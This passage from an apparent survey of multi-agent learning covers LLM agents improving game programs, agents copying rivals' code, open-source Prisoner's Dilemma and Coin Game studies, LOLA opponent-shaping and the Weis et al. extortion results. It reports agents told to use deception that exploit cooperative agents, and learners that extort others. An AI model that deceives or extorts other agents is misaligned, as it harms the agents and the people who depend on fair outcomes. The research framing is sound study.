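Fu and colleagues conclude that the ability to improve is separate from the ability to write a good first program, but the evidence is mixed. An agent that starts at 0.90 has little room to rise, and one that starts high by luck will tend to fall. The main results also come from a single learning run. When the researchers repeated the first two rounds four times, the six agents' second-round ranks in Gomoku varied by a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.7 places. Some changes in performance may come from fixing or introducing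 bugs, since a program that crashes forfeits the game. For example, DeepSeek's first chess program failed on every move.

In a longer, seven-round test on Gomoku and one of the coding tasks, most of the gains came before round 4, and the rankings mostly settled after that.

Learning from rivals was unreliable. Gemini's second Gomoku program scored 0.794 with only its own logs, but 0.118 with access to everyone's code. Claude's score rose from 0.520 to 0.951 with the same access. The researchers didn't test agents that saw rivals' code without logs, because they expected blind imitation. Doubao and DeepSeek still imitated in Hold'em, dropping their own approach to copy a rival's, and the agents' scores moved closer together. When agents learn this way, the field can fill up with near-clones, which distorts any ranking based on average payoff.

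The open-source games used the ten-turn Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take each other's coins at the owner's expense. Each agent ran on Kimi-K2 and was told to maximise its payoff, to do so without exploiting anyone, or to use deception where it helped. GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the programs from rounds after the first as ignoring the rival's previous program.

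The agents' programs became more complex in the Coin Game but simpler in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they ended up close to tit for tat, a strategy that is also common in training data. Programs analysed the rival's code most in the first round and later relied more on the history of play. The deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones to some degree but didn't substantially outperform their opponents overall. This is moderately good news for cooperation, although the study covers only one model and two-player games.

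### Learners that anticipate other learners

An agent can also learn with the other agents' learning in mind. The best-known early method is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two players' policy settings and V₁ for the first player's expected payoff. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂),

treating θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA learner adjusts θ₁ to increase

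V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change it expects the opponent to make next. Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the learner can choose a policy partly for what it will teach the opponent.

A simple repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows the difference. Player 2 cooperates on each turn with probability y. Player 1 cooperates with probability s if player 2 cooperated on the previous turn, and otherwise defects. Over a long match, player 2 averages

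1 + 4sy − y − sy²

points a turn. The slope of this with respect to y is 4s − 1 − 2sy. If s is 1/2 or more, the slope is never negative, so a player 2 that learns in small steps will keep raising y until it always cooperates. If s is below 1/4, the slope is always negative, and player 2 will learn to defect.

If player 1 is an ordinary learner, it lowers s because returning cooperation reduces its score with y held fixed. Player 2 then learns to defect, and both end up with 1 point a turn. A player 1 that anticipates player 2's learning can keep s at 1/2, so that player 2 learns to cooperate on every turn. Player 2 then averages 1.5 points a turn, while player 1 averages 4. This is extortion like that of the zero-determinant strategies described earlier, except that it now works through the opponent's learning.

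Weis and colleagues divide later methods into two groups. Methods in the first group, such as LOLA, calculate the opponent's next update. They have to assume a particular learning rule, and that assumption becomes inconsistent if the opponent is anticipating them too. In the second group, a slow learner watches a fast one over many updates and discovers how to influence it, which requires a fixed division between slow and fast learners. An earlier study that Weis and colleagues build on found that learners of this kind first learn to extort ordinary learners, and that when two extortioners meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

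Weis and colleagues got the same effect without either device. They trained small sequence models, which are related to language models but much simpler, on Prisoner's Dilemma matches of 100 turns. Each agent played half its matches against another learner and the rest against randomly generated fixed policies that responded only to the previous turn. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they had, so they had to work it out during the match.

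The learners ended up cooperating with one another under two different training methods. They ended up defecting if the researchers removed the fixed opponents or told the agents whom they were playing. Further experiments tested the explanation in stages:

1. An agent trained only against fixed policies learned to find the best response to a new opponent during a match.
2. The researchers froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
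3. Two of these extortioners then trained against each other, and both became more cooperative.

An evaluator may see the same learning method lead to cooperation or defection depending on the training opponents. Weis and colleagues suggest that the approach could scale to large models, which already adapt to what is in their prompt. Huynh and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because the mechanism needs agents that find the best response during a match, and their five models rarely did. The experiments also cover only one two-player game.

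An agent that adapts well may also be easy to exploit, as the second stage shows. An evaluator can check for this by adding a fixed opponent that cooperates half the time after the agent cooperates and never after it defects. If the agent learns to cooperate on every turn, it will score 1.5 to the opponent's 4. The pair's joint welfare is 5.5 out of a possible 6, so the evaluator needs a measure of one-sided harm to detect the exploitation.
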